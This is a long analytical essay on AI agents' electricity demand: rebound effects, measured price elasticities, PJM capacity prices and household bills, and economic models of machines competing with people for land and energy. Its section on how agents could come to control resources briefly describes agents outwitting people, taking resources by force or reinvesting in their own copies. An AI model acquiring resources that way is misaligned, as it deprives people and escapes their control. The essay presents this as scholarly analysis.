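The best-known case against Jevons comes from data centres. Between 2010 and 2018, their computing grew by an estimated 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 TWh (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020). *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts from these estimates and argues that AI will break the pattern.

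Computing grew to 6.5 times its original level, so electricity per unit of computing must have fallen by 84%, or about 20% a year. Chips improved, software let several customers share one server, and companies moved their work from small, badly cooled server rooms to large cloud data centres.

The plateau is weaker evidence for frugality than it looks, because it shows only that efficiency can keep pace with very fast growth for eight years, not that efficiency lowers total use. With no growth in computing, the same efficiency gains would have cut electricity use by 84%, but growth offset slightly more than that saving. If cheaper computing had caused all the growth, the rebound would have been about 107%, but smartphones, streaming and rising incomes would have increased demand anyway.

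Estimates differ on when the plateau ended. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) uses an IEA series in which growth in energy use speeds up to about 12% a year from 2017. It attributes this to cloud computing, online media, social networks and the rise of AI. According to older IEA figures, data-centre workloads grew by 340% between 2015 and 2022 and their energy use by 20 to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by roughly 13 to 17% a year, slower than the 20% a year during the plateau.

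Some of the earlier savings can't be repeated. A company can move out of an inefficient server room only once, and overhead at the best large sites has stayed at a PUE of around 1.1. Wiesner and colleagues argue that chips are also approaching physical limits. This seems premature for AI, since work per watt on the leading chips still grows by 30 to 40% a year and better software adds to it. Their stronger argument is that demand now grows fast enough to outpace efficiency gains larger than those of the 2010s.

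### What AI marketplaces show

The most careful estimate for AI comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models from many companies. They looked at open-weight models that several providers offer at different prices. Each model is the same whichever provider runs it, so a difference in use is more likely to come from the price. Comparing cheap models with expensive ones would mislead, because better models cost more and still attract customers.

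With 32,539 daily observations, they estimated

**log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects**

where the fixed effects absorb everything that stays constant for a model on a given day, or for a provider of a given model. Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model raised it to 1.08, and the strictest version gave 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

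The central elasticity estimate is above 1, but Demirer and colleagues interpret it as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. If one of twenty providers cuts its price, it can take customers from the other nineteen without anyone using more AI, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than for one provider. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap providers automatically, so part of the measured response isn't a decision by customers. Demand could respond more strongly in the long run because firms need time to build products around a cheaper model.

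OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports how use changed during a promotion from 27 July to 14 August 2026 on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and the mid-range Terra. Together with OpenAI's own price cuts, the discounts reached 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, which implies price elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. Sol, the most capable version, launched on the same day and stayed at full price, and its use rose only 1.1-fold.

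Here, too, much of the response may have been users switching from other models. The two discounted models went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform, and about three quarters of that gain in share came from other companies' models. But a competitor can lose share while its volume grows, and most competitors' volume did grow. The discounts raised the platform's total by somewhere between zero, if they only moved customers around, and about 8%, if they left the use of all other models unchanged. OpenRouter didn't publish enough data to narrow that range.

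The change persisted after the promotion ended. Over the next six days, daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than the promotion's average, although OpenAI's lower list prices were still in effect.

The table compares the AI figures with three estimates for rented computing in general that Hull and Sattath collected. The last two figures are calculated from the discounts and include switching between models.

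| Market | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud machines, recent averages by type | 0.63–0.94 |
| Cloud machines, spot and on-demand | About 0.5 |
| AI tokens, between providers of one model | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna during the discount | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra during the discount | 1.9 |

The cloud estimates fall as the market gets older, much as lighting did, although three studies with different methods can't establish a trend.

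Other evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes demand as inelastic overall but reports signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap and fast models, which developers built into so many products that total use soared. In June, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. If energy per token had also halved, total energy use would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level. In September, the chief economist of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told Fortune that cheaper tokens had not led to a rush for the best models.

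Bain's numbers would imply an elasticity of about 2.5 if only price had changed, but models also improved that year, and many companies bought tokens for the first time. OpenRouter's growth shows how much such changes matter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts its volume at 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as much. At an elasticity of 1.11, prices would have had to fall more than 5,000-fold to cause that increase.

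Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, dropped about 1,000-fold in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. If the better models also use more energy per token, switching to them offsets part of each efficiency gain, even if customers buy no more tokens. An elasticity measured on one unchanged model doesn't capture this effect.

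The market-wide elasticity is thus probably below 1 in the short run, and nobody has measured it over several years. Even a value below 1 wouldn't make total electricity use fall while demand grows for other reasons. Suppose demand at constant prices doubles in a year and each token takes a third less energy, a 1.5-fold gain. Then

**growth in total energy = 2 × 1.5^(ε − 1)**

Without efficiency gains, total energy use would rise by 100%. With them, it still rises, by 77% if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 126% if it is 1.3. Efficiency therefore reduces the increase at the lower elasticity but adds to it at the higher one.

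### Why agents may raise the elasticity

Human attention limited the use of earlier digital services. A video service can halve its energy use per hour, but its customers still have a limited number of hours to watch. Wiesner and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons computing demand used to level off. Agents are less constrained by human attention, because they can work while their users sleep and a user with enough money can run a hundred at once.

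Cheaper tokens also make more work worth paying for. If an agent charges $2 to check an invoice and finds errors worth an average of 50 cents per invoice, the firm checks only suspicious invoices. If the price falls to 20 cents, the firm checks them all. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as work crossing a participation threshold. When many tasks sit just below the threshold, a small price cut can cause a large jump in use.

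People may also want more computation per task. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that demand for deeper reasoning grows as tokens get cheaper, since models can use more computation to check and refine their answers. A second model can grade the first model's work, which adds calls whose output no human reads.

Agents can create work for other agents as well. Code that one agent writes needs testing, and an agent that sends emails to suppliers may get replies from their agents, which then need answers. If every task leads to r further tasks on average, one human request causes

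**1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) tasks**

as long as r is below 1. That is two tasks at r = 0.5 and five at r = 0.8. At 1 or above, the chain continues until it reaches a budget, a hardware limit or a rule that stops it.

Lower prices can raise r by making more follow-up tasks affordable. Suppose the price of tokens halves and r rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Use then rises 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 1.3, even though people make no more requests than before. These values of r are invented, and no one has published a measurement. A company with complete logs could measure r by recording which agent tasks were started by a person and which by other agents.

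### Where demand could level off

Wiesner and colleagues go further and call demand for reasoning AI "virtually unbounded", because more computation keeps improving the results. They expect that even a tenfold gain in hardware and a thousandfold gain in software would go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. But demand can only be unlimited if the improvement stays worth the extra computation, and in the laboratory tests by Kim and colleagues, the same gain in accuracy took about thirty times as long at the end as at the beginning.

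Many uses don't need the best available model. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, the models people chose for programming averaged 0.51 and those for translation only 0.32, when the best model scored above 0.7. A company that already translates all its documents well enough has little reason to translate them again. Programming is less clear-cut, because better and cheaper agents let people start software projects they would never have attempted otherwise.

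The cost of human work around the agent can also hold demand back. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) predicts that use of AI systems that evaluate work will rise only if there is unmet demand and other costs don't dominate. Suppose a task needs $1 of tokens and $4 of a person's time for review. A tenfold fall in the token price lowers the total from $5 to $4.10. If demand for finished tasks has an elasticity of 1.3, the firm orders about 29% more of them. If energy per token also falls tenfold, total energy use falls by 87%.

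That protection disappears if agents take over the review. Both costs then fall together, and the elasticity of 1.3 applies in full. *The Headless Firm* identifies a cost that could remain, which is the expected damage from mistakes when an agent acts instead of drafting. A bank may want a person to approve large payments however cheap tokens become. Whether a firm keeps human approval could therefore affect rebound more than the model's efficiency does.

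Budgets limit energy use less than one might expect. Fortune's June article mentions a company that capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. An employee who always reaches the cap buys twice as many tokens when the price halves. That is an elasticity of 1, so under the cap electricity use would stay the same, rather than fall, as efficiency improves.

Governments could also set limits. Wiesner and colleagues favour caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes on resource use. If a tax rose enough to cancel the price drop from greater efficiency, customers would have no reason to buy more tokens, and a tenfold efficiency gain would cut energy use by the full 90%. However, users would not get cheaper computing.

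### Savings and growth outside the data centre

The IEA estimates that wide use of AI in factories, buildings and vehicles could save 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is three times the electricity it projects all data centres will use that year in its Base Case. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%.

The world's final users consume roughly 450 EJ a year, so 1 to 4% is between 4.5 and 18 EJ. The growth effect could cancel anywhere from a third of the saving to more than all of it. With 4.3 EJ added for data centres, the net result ranges from a saving of about 4 EJ to an increase of about 9 EJ. This sum is rough because data centres are used for much besides AI and the saving depends on companies adopting the technology.

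Efficiency gains in some industries make fossil fuels cheaper. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. Lower costs can increase fuel sales, even if each well uses less energy.

The most detailed estimate by sector dates from July 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, matched data on which jobs AI can affect to the energy use of American commercial buildings, industry and freight. Work that AI could in theory affect accounts for about 3,500 TWh a year across all fuels, and work where people already use it for about 400 TWh. For each sector, they calculated

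**change in energy = exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1]**

plus any entirely new uses. Energy use rises once activity grows by more than the efficiency gain divided by one minus that gain. With a gain of 20%, the break-even point is 25% more activity.

The first three columns of figures below use the midpoints of the ranges that He and colleagues assume. The last column gives their own results for full adoption.

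| US sector | Efficiency gain | Growth in activity | Break-even growth | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 15% | 12% | 17% | −64 TWh |
| Industry | 17% | 58% | 20% | +366 TWh |
| Freight and commercial transport | 20% | 72% | 25% | +328 TWh |

Overall, energy use rises by about 630 TWh a year, nearly three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2025. The 90% range is 150 to 1,200 TWh. Offices save energy in these results because cheaper lighting and heating don't lead firms to occupy much more space, but customers buy more goods and deliveries when prices fall.

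The increases depend on very large assumed growth in activity. Industrial output would have to rise by more than half in response to a 17% efficiency gain. He and colleagues had no measurements of AI's rebound in these sectors, so they drew on studies of other technologies, including an estimate of about 32% for road transport. In most rebound research, 32% means that about a third of the saving is lost, so a 20% efficiency gain would still cut energy use by almost 14%. If a model instead treats 32% as the growth in activity, the same efficiency gain raises energy use by about 6%. He and colleagues also report results with a more conservative conversion, which roughly halves the total increase, to 320 TWh.

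The increase would fall mainly on states with a lot of industry and freight, such as Louisiana, Indiana and Texas. Changes would be much smaller in New York and Massachusetts, where offices account for more of the energy use.

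## Price evidence on competition with households

Households and data centres buy electricity from the same grids, so a new data centre can change what its neighbours pay even if they never use AI. The extra demand raises the price for everyone if power plants are scarce, but if the grid has spare capacity, the data centre pays part of the grid's fixed costs and other customers' bills fall.

### How a large new user changes other bills

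Suppose a grid's lines and substations cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 20 TWh. Each MWh then carries $50 of fixed cost. A group of data centres arrives and uses another 5 TWh. If the existing equipment can serve them, the fixed cost falls to $40 per MWh. If they need new equipment costing $500 million a year, it rises to $60. Other customers gain only if

**new fixed costs ÷ new sales < old fixed costs ÷ old sales**

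In this example, the new equipment has to cost less than $250 million a year.

But demand from data centres raises the price of generation. Grid operators call on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. If data centres push that price up by $4 per MWh, a US household that uses 10.5 MWh a year pays $42 more for generation. If the network had spare capacity, the household also saves $105 on fixed costs, for a net saving of $63. If plants are scarce and the price rises by $15 per MWh instead, the household pays about $53 more overall, even after the $105 saving.

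According to the IEA, recovering the capital cost of plants and networks makes up around 40 to 60% of a power system's total cost, so prices depend partly on how fully customers use the equipment. Data centres help because their demand is steady, with an average draw that is typically 75 to 90% of their own peak. But a steady user also draws power when everyone else's demand peaks, and many data centres reserve far more grid capacity than they use. A company can also build a data centre in a year or two, while a major transmission line or power plant usually takes much longer. The same data centre could therefore raise prices at first and lower them once supply has caught up.

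The IEA compared US states, EU countries and three Asian countries from 2019 to 2024 and found only a weak relationship between growth in demand and real retail prices. In the EU, prices often rose where demand was flat or falling, perhaps because high prices had discouraged use.

Traders in Texas did not seem to expect a shortage either. In March 2026, the price of electricity for delivery in later years was roughly flat through to 2030, despite the state's huge queue of data-centre projects. The IEA attributes this partly to rapid growth in solar, wind and batteries, and to doubts that many of the projects will go ahead. But few people trade electricity so far ahead, so these prices are an imperfect guide.

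### The PJM capacity auctions

The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes the Northern Virginia data-centre cluster.

Besides electricity itself, PJM's customers pay for capacity, a commitment by plant owners to be available when needed. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from the cheapest upwards. Large customers can also offer to cut their use at peak times. Every accepted bidder receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. If offers below $100 cover 99% of the need and the last 1% costs $300, every accepted bidder gets $300. A small addition to demand can therefore greatly increase what customers pay for all capacity.

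The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which covers the latest auction, held in July 2026. Each delivery year starts in June. The last column gives the cost that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centres.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
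| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

S&P Global (2026) cites the estimate for 2025/26. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave Utility Dive the figure for the latest auction and a total of $29.4 billion for all four. Subtracting the other three auctions from that total leaves $7.3 billion for 2026/27.

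A temporary cap has limited the price in the last three auctions, and each one reached it. The monitor measures data centres' effect by comparing the actual cost with what customers would have paid without them, so the cap shrinks the measured effect. The falling percentages therefore don't show that data centres are having less effect. PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest auction would have cleared at $555 in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois, at a total cost of $29.7 billion.

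Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost attributed to data centres for 2027/28 was for facilities that companies had not yet built when PJM held the auction. PJM (2025) had raised its forecast of peak demand for that year by about 5,250 megawatts, nearly 5,100 of them for data centres.

Such forecasts can change quickly. The July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, and PJM planned an extra purchase to fill the gap. By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to analysts cited in Howland's (2026) *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Even that shortfall could have pushed the July price to the cap, so it isn't clear that better forecasts would have saved households much.

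### What a household pays

Suppose a home adds 2.5 kilowatts to peak demand, about twice the average draw of a US household. At the latest price, its capacity charge is

**0.0025 megawatts × $325 × 365 days ≈ $297 a year**

At the 2024/25 price, the charge would have been $26. The increase is about $23 a month. If data centres account for 38% of the new charge, as the monitor estimates, they cost this household about $9 a month.

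Bills vary widely. PJM (2026) points out that customers will not pay the full $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts. Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* reports PJM's estimate that the 2026/27 auction would add 1.5 to 5% to some customers' bills. Utility Dive reports that the July 2026 auction should change bills very little when it takes effect in June 2028, because its price is close to the previous one. The charge would still be about eleven times as high as in 2024/25.

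Capacity costs are only part of the increase. The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose by 54% in 2025, from $43.5 billion to $67 billion, according to Utility Dive. Bowring argues that data centres have also made energy and transmission more expensive. But natural gas prices rose in 2025 too, and gas plants often set the price of electricity, so data centres can't explain the whole increase.

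*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that residents' power bills rose by about 20% and attributes most of the rise to the design of PJM's auctions. It also estimates that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The IEA also mentions long delays in connecting new power plants and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for their capacity.

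These explanations are compatible with the monitor's. When supply is tight, removing either the data centres or the modelling errors would lower the price steeply, so the costs attributed to each can add up to more than the total increase. Neither figure therefore measures how much of the increase should be attributed to that cause alone.

High prices would do households less harm if they quickly attracted new power plants. So far they have attracted few. Only 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation cleared the July auction, down from 774 in the one before. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than the capped price to be viable. New Jersey's regulator says in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that investors are also deterred because they don't know how many data centres will arrive or how PJM will change its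 market. For now, most of the money goes to the owners of existing plants. One of them, Constellation Energy, expects about $2.2 billion in capacity revenue for 2028/29.

### States where growth came with lower prices

PJM's recent experience is not typical of the United States. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a March presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, reports that prices tended to fall in states where demand grew and rise where it shrank. Large data-centre loads did not appear to change this pattern. Much of the recent growth in costs came from transmission and local distribution lines, while new supply was relatively cheap, so states with growing sales could spread the cost of the lines over more electricity.

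Average inflation-adjusted US electricity prices have not risen much either. In 2025 they were 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*. Prices largely kept pace with inflation until 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025. A literature review, *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, attributes that change to a range of regional factors rather than load growth alone.

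A correlation between growth and low prices doesn't show that growth lowered prices, because data centres may choose states where electricity is already cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have data centers raised your electric bill*, tried to separate these two explanations. They used a 1947 plan for the US interstate highways, because data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often follow the highways. The plan helps predict where data centres are today, but its makers could not have based the routes on today's electricity prices.

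One study found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024. This is the best available evidence that data centres can reduce bills, but the method has a weakness. Highways attract factories, warehouses and people as well as data centres, and these also affect electricity prices. If the analysis didn't fully account for them, it may attribute some of those effects to data centres.

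A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2024, before PJM's first high capacity price took effect in June 2025. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, nevertheless headlined the results *New Study Confirms What We’ve Been Saying* and concluded that data centres "are lowering your electric bill". The study can't show that this is true now, least of all in PJM. Berkeley Lab and Brattle are more careful in their presentation, warning that "the past may not be a prelude" and citing PJM as an example.

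*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that existing data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices in the continental United States by 3 to 5% on average, and by much more near the main clusters. The estimate comes from a simulation of which power plants run in each hour. Retail prices could still have fallen. If wholesale electricity makes up 40% of a bill, a 4% rise in its price adds only 1.6% to the bill, and spreading fixed costs over more customers can save more than that.

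State averages also hide local price effects near data centres. *Don't blame the data centers* reports that in California, the cost of congestion on the local grid rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after the first data centre opened at a given point. A household that paid the full increase would spend about $24 more a year. Such congestion can eventually justify new transmission lines, which a much larger group of customers then pays for.

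### Tariffs for large users

Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends partly on how regulators divide the costs. Suppose a utility spends $30 million a year on equipment for a data centre that reserves 500 megawatts but draws only 240. If the data centre pays for just the share of its reservation that it uses, it covers $14.4 million and other customers pay $15.6 million. If the tariff makes it pay for at least 80% of its reservation, it covers $24 million and the others pay $6 million.

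Virginia has approved a tariff for users above 25 megawatts with steady demand. From January 2027, it will impose minimum charges, long-term commitments and fees for leaving early. These rules protect households best when a data centre closes or never reaches full use. They protect households less when generation is scarce, because households still pay the higher market price.

Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has proposed roughly doubling the price it charges data centres above 5 megawatts. The extra revenue could hold down other customers' bills, but the higher price probably wouldn't deter many AI companies, since electricity makes up only about 7% of their data centres' costs.

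### Duties to bring new generation

Regulators can also make a data centre supply its own electricity. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to locate next to power plants. If the plants are new, they add supply along with the demand, which limits upward pressure on the market price. If a data centre instead buys the output of an existing plant, other customers lose that supply and may pay more. A site that generates its own power may also buy less from the grid, leaving others to cover more of the network's fixed costs.

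PJM planned to limit supply to large users at critical times if they didn't bring matching new generation. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC held that the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory.

For the extra purchase, PJM itself would buy new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years, paying at most $555 per megawatt-day on average. At that price, filling the original gap of 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year, while 630 megawatts would cost about $130 million. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, partly over who should pay (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

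Under the amended plan, which PJM (2026) filed on 29 October, the purchase would start in March 2027 and PJM would divide the cost according to the growth of large users in each area. But PJM charges electricity suppliers rather than the data centres themselves, and a supplier could spread the cost over all its customers. Households therefore depend on their state regulators to stop suppliers from doing so. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM itself sees the plan's success as depending on such protection.

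### Flexible connections

A data centre that can cut its electricity use when the grid is under strain needs fewer power plants and lines. The IEA calculates that existing power systems could accommodate all the data-centre capacity it expects by 2035 if the new sites were flexible for about 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1 to 1% of the time).

The cost of standing idle for that long looks bearable. An AI data centre costs $8,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt a year, so switching everything off for 1% of the time wastes $80 to $100 per kilowatt. That is less than the cost of buying capacity at PJM's latest price, about $119 per kilowatt a year. A site with batteries or its own generators could keep its computers running and lose even less.

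Several things discourage operators from pausing work. Companies that rent out space often don't know which of their tenants' work can wait, and many contracts penalise interruptions. Idle chips also earn nothing, so the loss from pausing is larger than the cost of the hardware. The IEA expects a faster grid connection to persuade more operators than a payment would, because getting online early is worth so much to them. Agents could make pausing easier, since an agent that tests software overnight can stop for an hour without anyone noticing.

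FERC is considering wider reforms. In a filing with FERC, PJM proposes to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other proposals before FERC in November concerned flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

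### Pledges and moratoriums

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from electricity price rises caused by their data centres. They could do so by paying for grid upgrades or new power plants, but the pledge is not binding.

Bowring argues that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's present rules. A data centre that pays all its own bills still adds to demand in the shared auction, which raises the price for everyone else. He proposes that data centres contract for their own generation or, failing that, buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Households would then no longer pay for mistaken forecasts of data-centre growth. Such a change by PJM could protect households more than any pledge, but data centres would bear more of the risk.

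Some governments have stopped or limited construction. Singapore temporarily restricted new data centres and now allocates capacity in rounds. NetChoice reports that several local governments in the United States have passed moratoriums and that state legislatures have discussed bans. Opposition has also added to the uncertainty around new projects, and developers have cancelled some of them. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warns that further restrictions could make data-centre projects riskier for lenders.

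A local moratorium on data centres can prevent congestion, noise and disputes over water, but it may not lower its supporters' electricity bills. In the latest auction, the same capacity price applied across all of PJM. If a Virginia county turns a data centre away and the developer builds in Ohio, households in that county still pay the higher price. They also lose the chance to share their local grid's fixed costs with a large new customer. Limits covering a whole grid would protect them better, though some of the demand would move to other regions.

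### What prices say about a hundredfold increase

In the PJM grid region, households already pay for data centres that companies haven't built, while in many other states growing demand has probably held bills down. Price data can't separate the effect of agents from that of other AI. If agents use 1 to 10% of data-centre electricity, their proportional share of the $6.3 billion in data-centre costs from the latest PJM auction would be $63 million to $630 million. Their real share could be higher, because the auction includes expected demand from future data centres, and many companies are building those with agents in mind.

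Current prices are a much poorer guide to a world with a hundred times as many agents. At today's energy use per task, those agents would need roughly 570 to 5,700 TWh a year, or 2 to 20% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Watten and colleagues estimate how household prices change with each doubling of data-centre capacity. Over a hundredfold rise, which is between six and seven doublings, their estimate would imply a 24% fall in prices. That result makes sense only if grids can add power lines and plants as cheaply as they did between 2015 and 2024.

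*Processing Power* warns, however, that wholesale prices could rise by 50% by 2028 if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily. That simulation covers only two more years, during which few new plants can open. Over a decade, high prices could pay for much more supply, or regulators could hold prices down and leave the shortage in place, as PJM's cap may be doing. There is no past price data on either response at a hundred times today's scale.

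## Economic theories of AI agents and people sharing scarce resources

Economists use models to work out how a hundredfold increase in AI agents might affect prices and wages, because no power grid has yet served that many. In most of the models, agents would multiply as long as each new one earned more than it cost. The models differ on whether the supply of land, energy and chips would keep up, and on who would own these resources.

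### People and machines as users of the same resources

Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as things that people own. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, drops this distinction and describes both as entities that absorb resources and supply services. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In his model, each group changes in size according to

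**number next year = number this year × G(resources per member)**

G equals 1 when each member absorbs just enough to maintain itself, which means food and housing for a person, and electricity and replacement chips for an agent. The group grows if its members absorb more than that and shrinks if they absorb less. This holds even if the agents don't want anything. For example, a company that buys more servers whenever its servers make a profit produces the same growth.

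People once had a similar arrangement with horses, feeding them in return for farm work. The number of American horses collapsed after tractors began doing that work more cheaply.

Korinek also applies this division to US spending statistics, counting consumption as human absorption and investment as machine absorption. In 2018, consumption was 68% of GDP and investment was 18%. He thinks the investment figure greatly understates absorption by AI, because companies record most of their AI spending as running costs. But investment normally includes new homes too, and companies buy most machines to make things for people, so the figure is a poor measure of what machines take away from people.

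The central idea is a frontier, the set of combinations of people and machines that an economy could sustain with a fixed supply of a resource such as land or energy. When machines are unproductive, each machine reduces the number of people the economy can sustain. Once machines produce enough for their own upkeep, an economy with machines can sustain more people than one without.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people share a fixed amount of land, and output rises with the square root of the work done, so four times as much work doubles output. Workers receive half the output as wages, and landowners receive the other half as rent. Each machine needs one unit of output a year for upkeep, and owners add machines until the last one adds only enough output to cover its upkeep. The human population stays at 1,000 here, although Korinek lets it change.

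| | No machines | Each machine does the work of 4 people | Each does the work of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 750 | 1,875 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Machines' upkeep | 0 | 750 | 1,875 |
| Wages | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Rent on land | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If people own the land, their total income rises from 1,000 to 1,250 and then to 2,125 units. People who own no land have only their wages, which halve and then halve again. A worker's wage always equals the upkeep of the fraction of a machine that could do the same job. That wage is a quarter of a unit in the second column and an eighth in the third.

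Now suppose the machines own the land and spend all the rent on more machines. If each machine does the work of four people, the number of machines grows from 750 to about 4,000, and total wages fall from 250 to about 120 units. The technology and land are the same as before, and only the owner has changed.

Korinek calls this kind of competition Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until people have barely enough to survive. Industrial countries escaped because output grew faster than population. Agents could bring the problem back, because a company can copy an agent in seconds and each copy may need less than the last. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, derives an "iron law" under which both wages and the number of people eventually approach zero if machines keep improving. There are three exceptions:

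- People keep all the property rights, and machines receive only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that people need to produce their own consumption goods.
- Machines can't do without some product that only human labour can make.

The first and third exceptions hold today, since people and companies own the agents, and chip factories, power plants and mines still need workers. The second does not hold, because data centres already compete with households for electricity, water and memory chips. Robots could eventually remove the third, leaving people dependent on their property rights.

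### How agents could come to control resources

AI agents cannot legally own land or power plants today, but Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) lists several ways they could gain control of resources. Someone could give them an initial endowment, which they could grow in the market by earning more or saving a larger share of their income than people do. They could also go outside the market and outwit people or take resources by force. Computer viruses, which aren't conscious, already use other people's electricity and hardware without their consent.

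Companies may be a more likely route. Korinek points to large technology firms, which accumulate wealth and spend much of it on their own growth, while individual shareholders have little control. Such firms spent about $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden School of Business, and the leading cloud companies now invest many times as much. People nominally own that money and expect a return on it. But if companies reinvest the returns in more computing for decades, a growing share of resources could serve machines even if no AI agent owns anything.

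*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. When machines copy themselves, the price system can misallocate resources, because part of the demand comes from the machines' own production. A standard defence of markets assumes that companies profit only by producing what people want.

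### Copied minds and falling wages

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts numbers on how fast such an economy might grow. His machine minds could be AI programs or "uploads", computer simulations of a particular person's brain. Either way, investors can make as many as they can find computers for. They stop when the wage that one more machine mind can earn only just covers what its computer costs them each year, which is

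**annual cost = computer price × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)**

The second term accounts for the value a computer loses while its owner uses it. Suppose a suitable computer costs $10,000, interest is 5% and computer prices fall at a continuous rate of 35% a year, which halves them every two years. The computer then costs $4,000 a year to use. Two years later, its price is $5,000 and it costs $2,000 a year to use. A person who competes for the same job has to accept the same pay, so human wages also halve every two years.

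Under assumptions Hanson considers cautious, world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Machine minds multiply even faster than output, so each has less and less to live on. People could still get rich if they kept a constant share of the capital. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about a conversation with Hanson, predicts that machines will vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people consume far more.

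This result depends on machines taking over every kind of job, but people might pay extra for a human waiter or nurse. If customers insist on human service for work worth 5% of output, the economy takes 27 months to double and human wages rise along with it.

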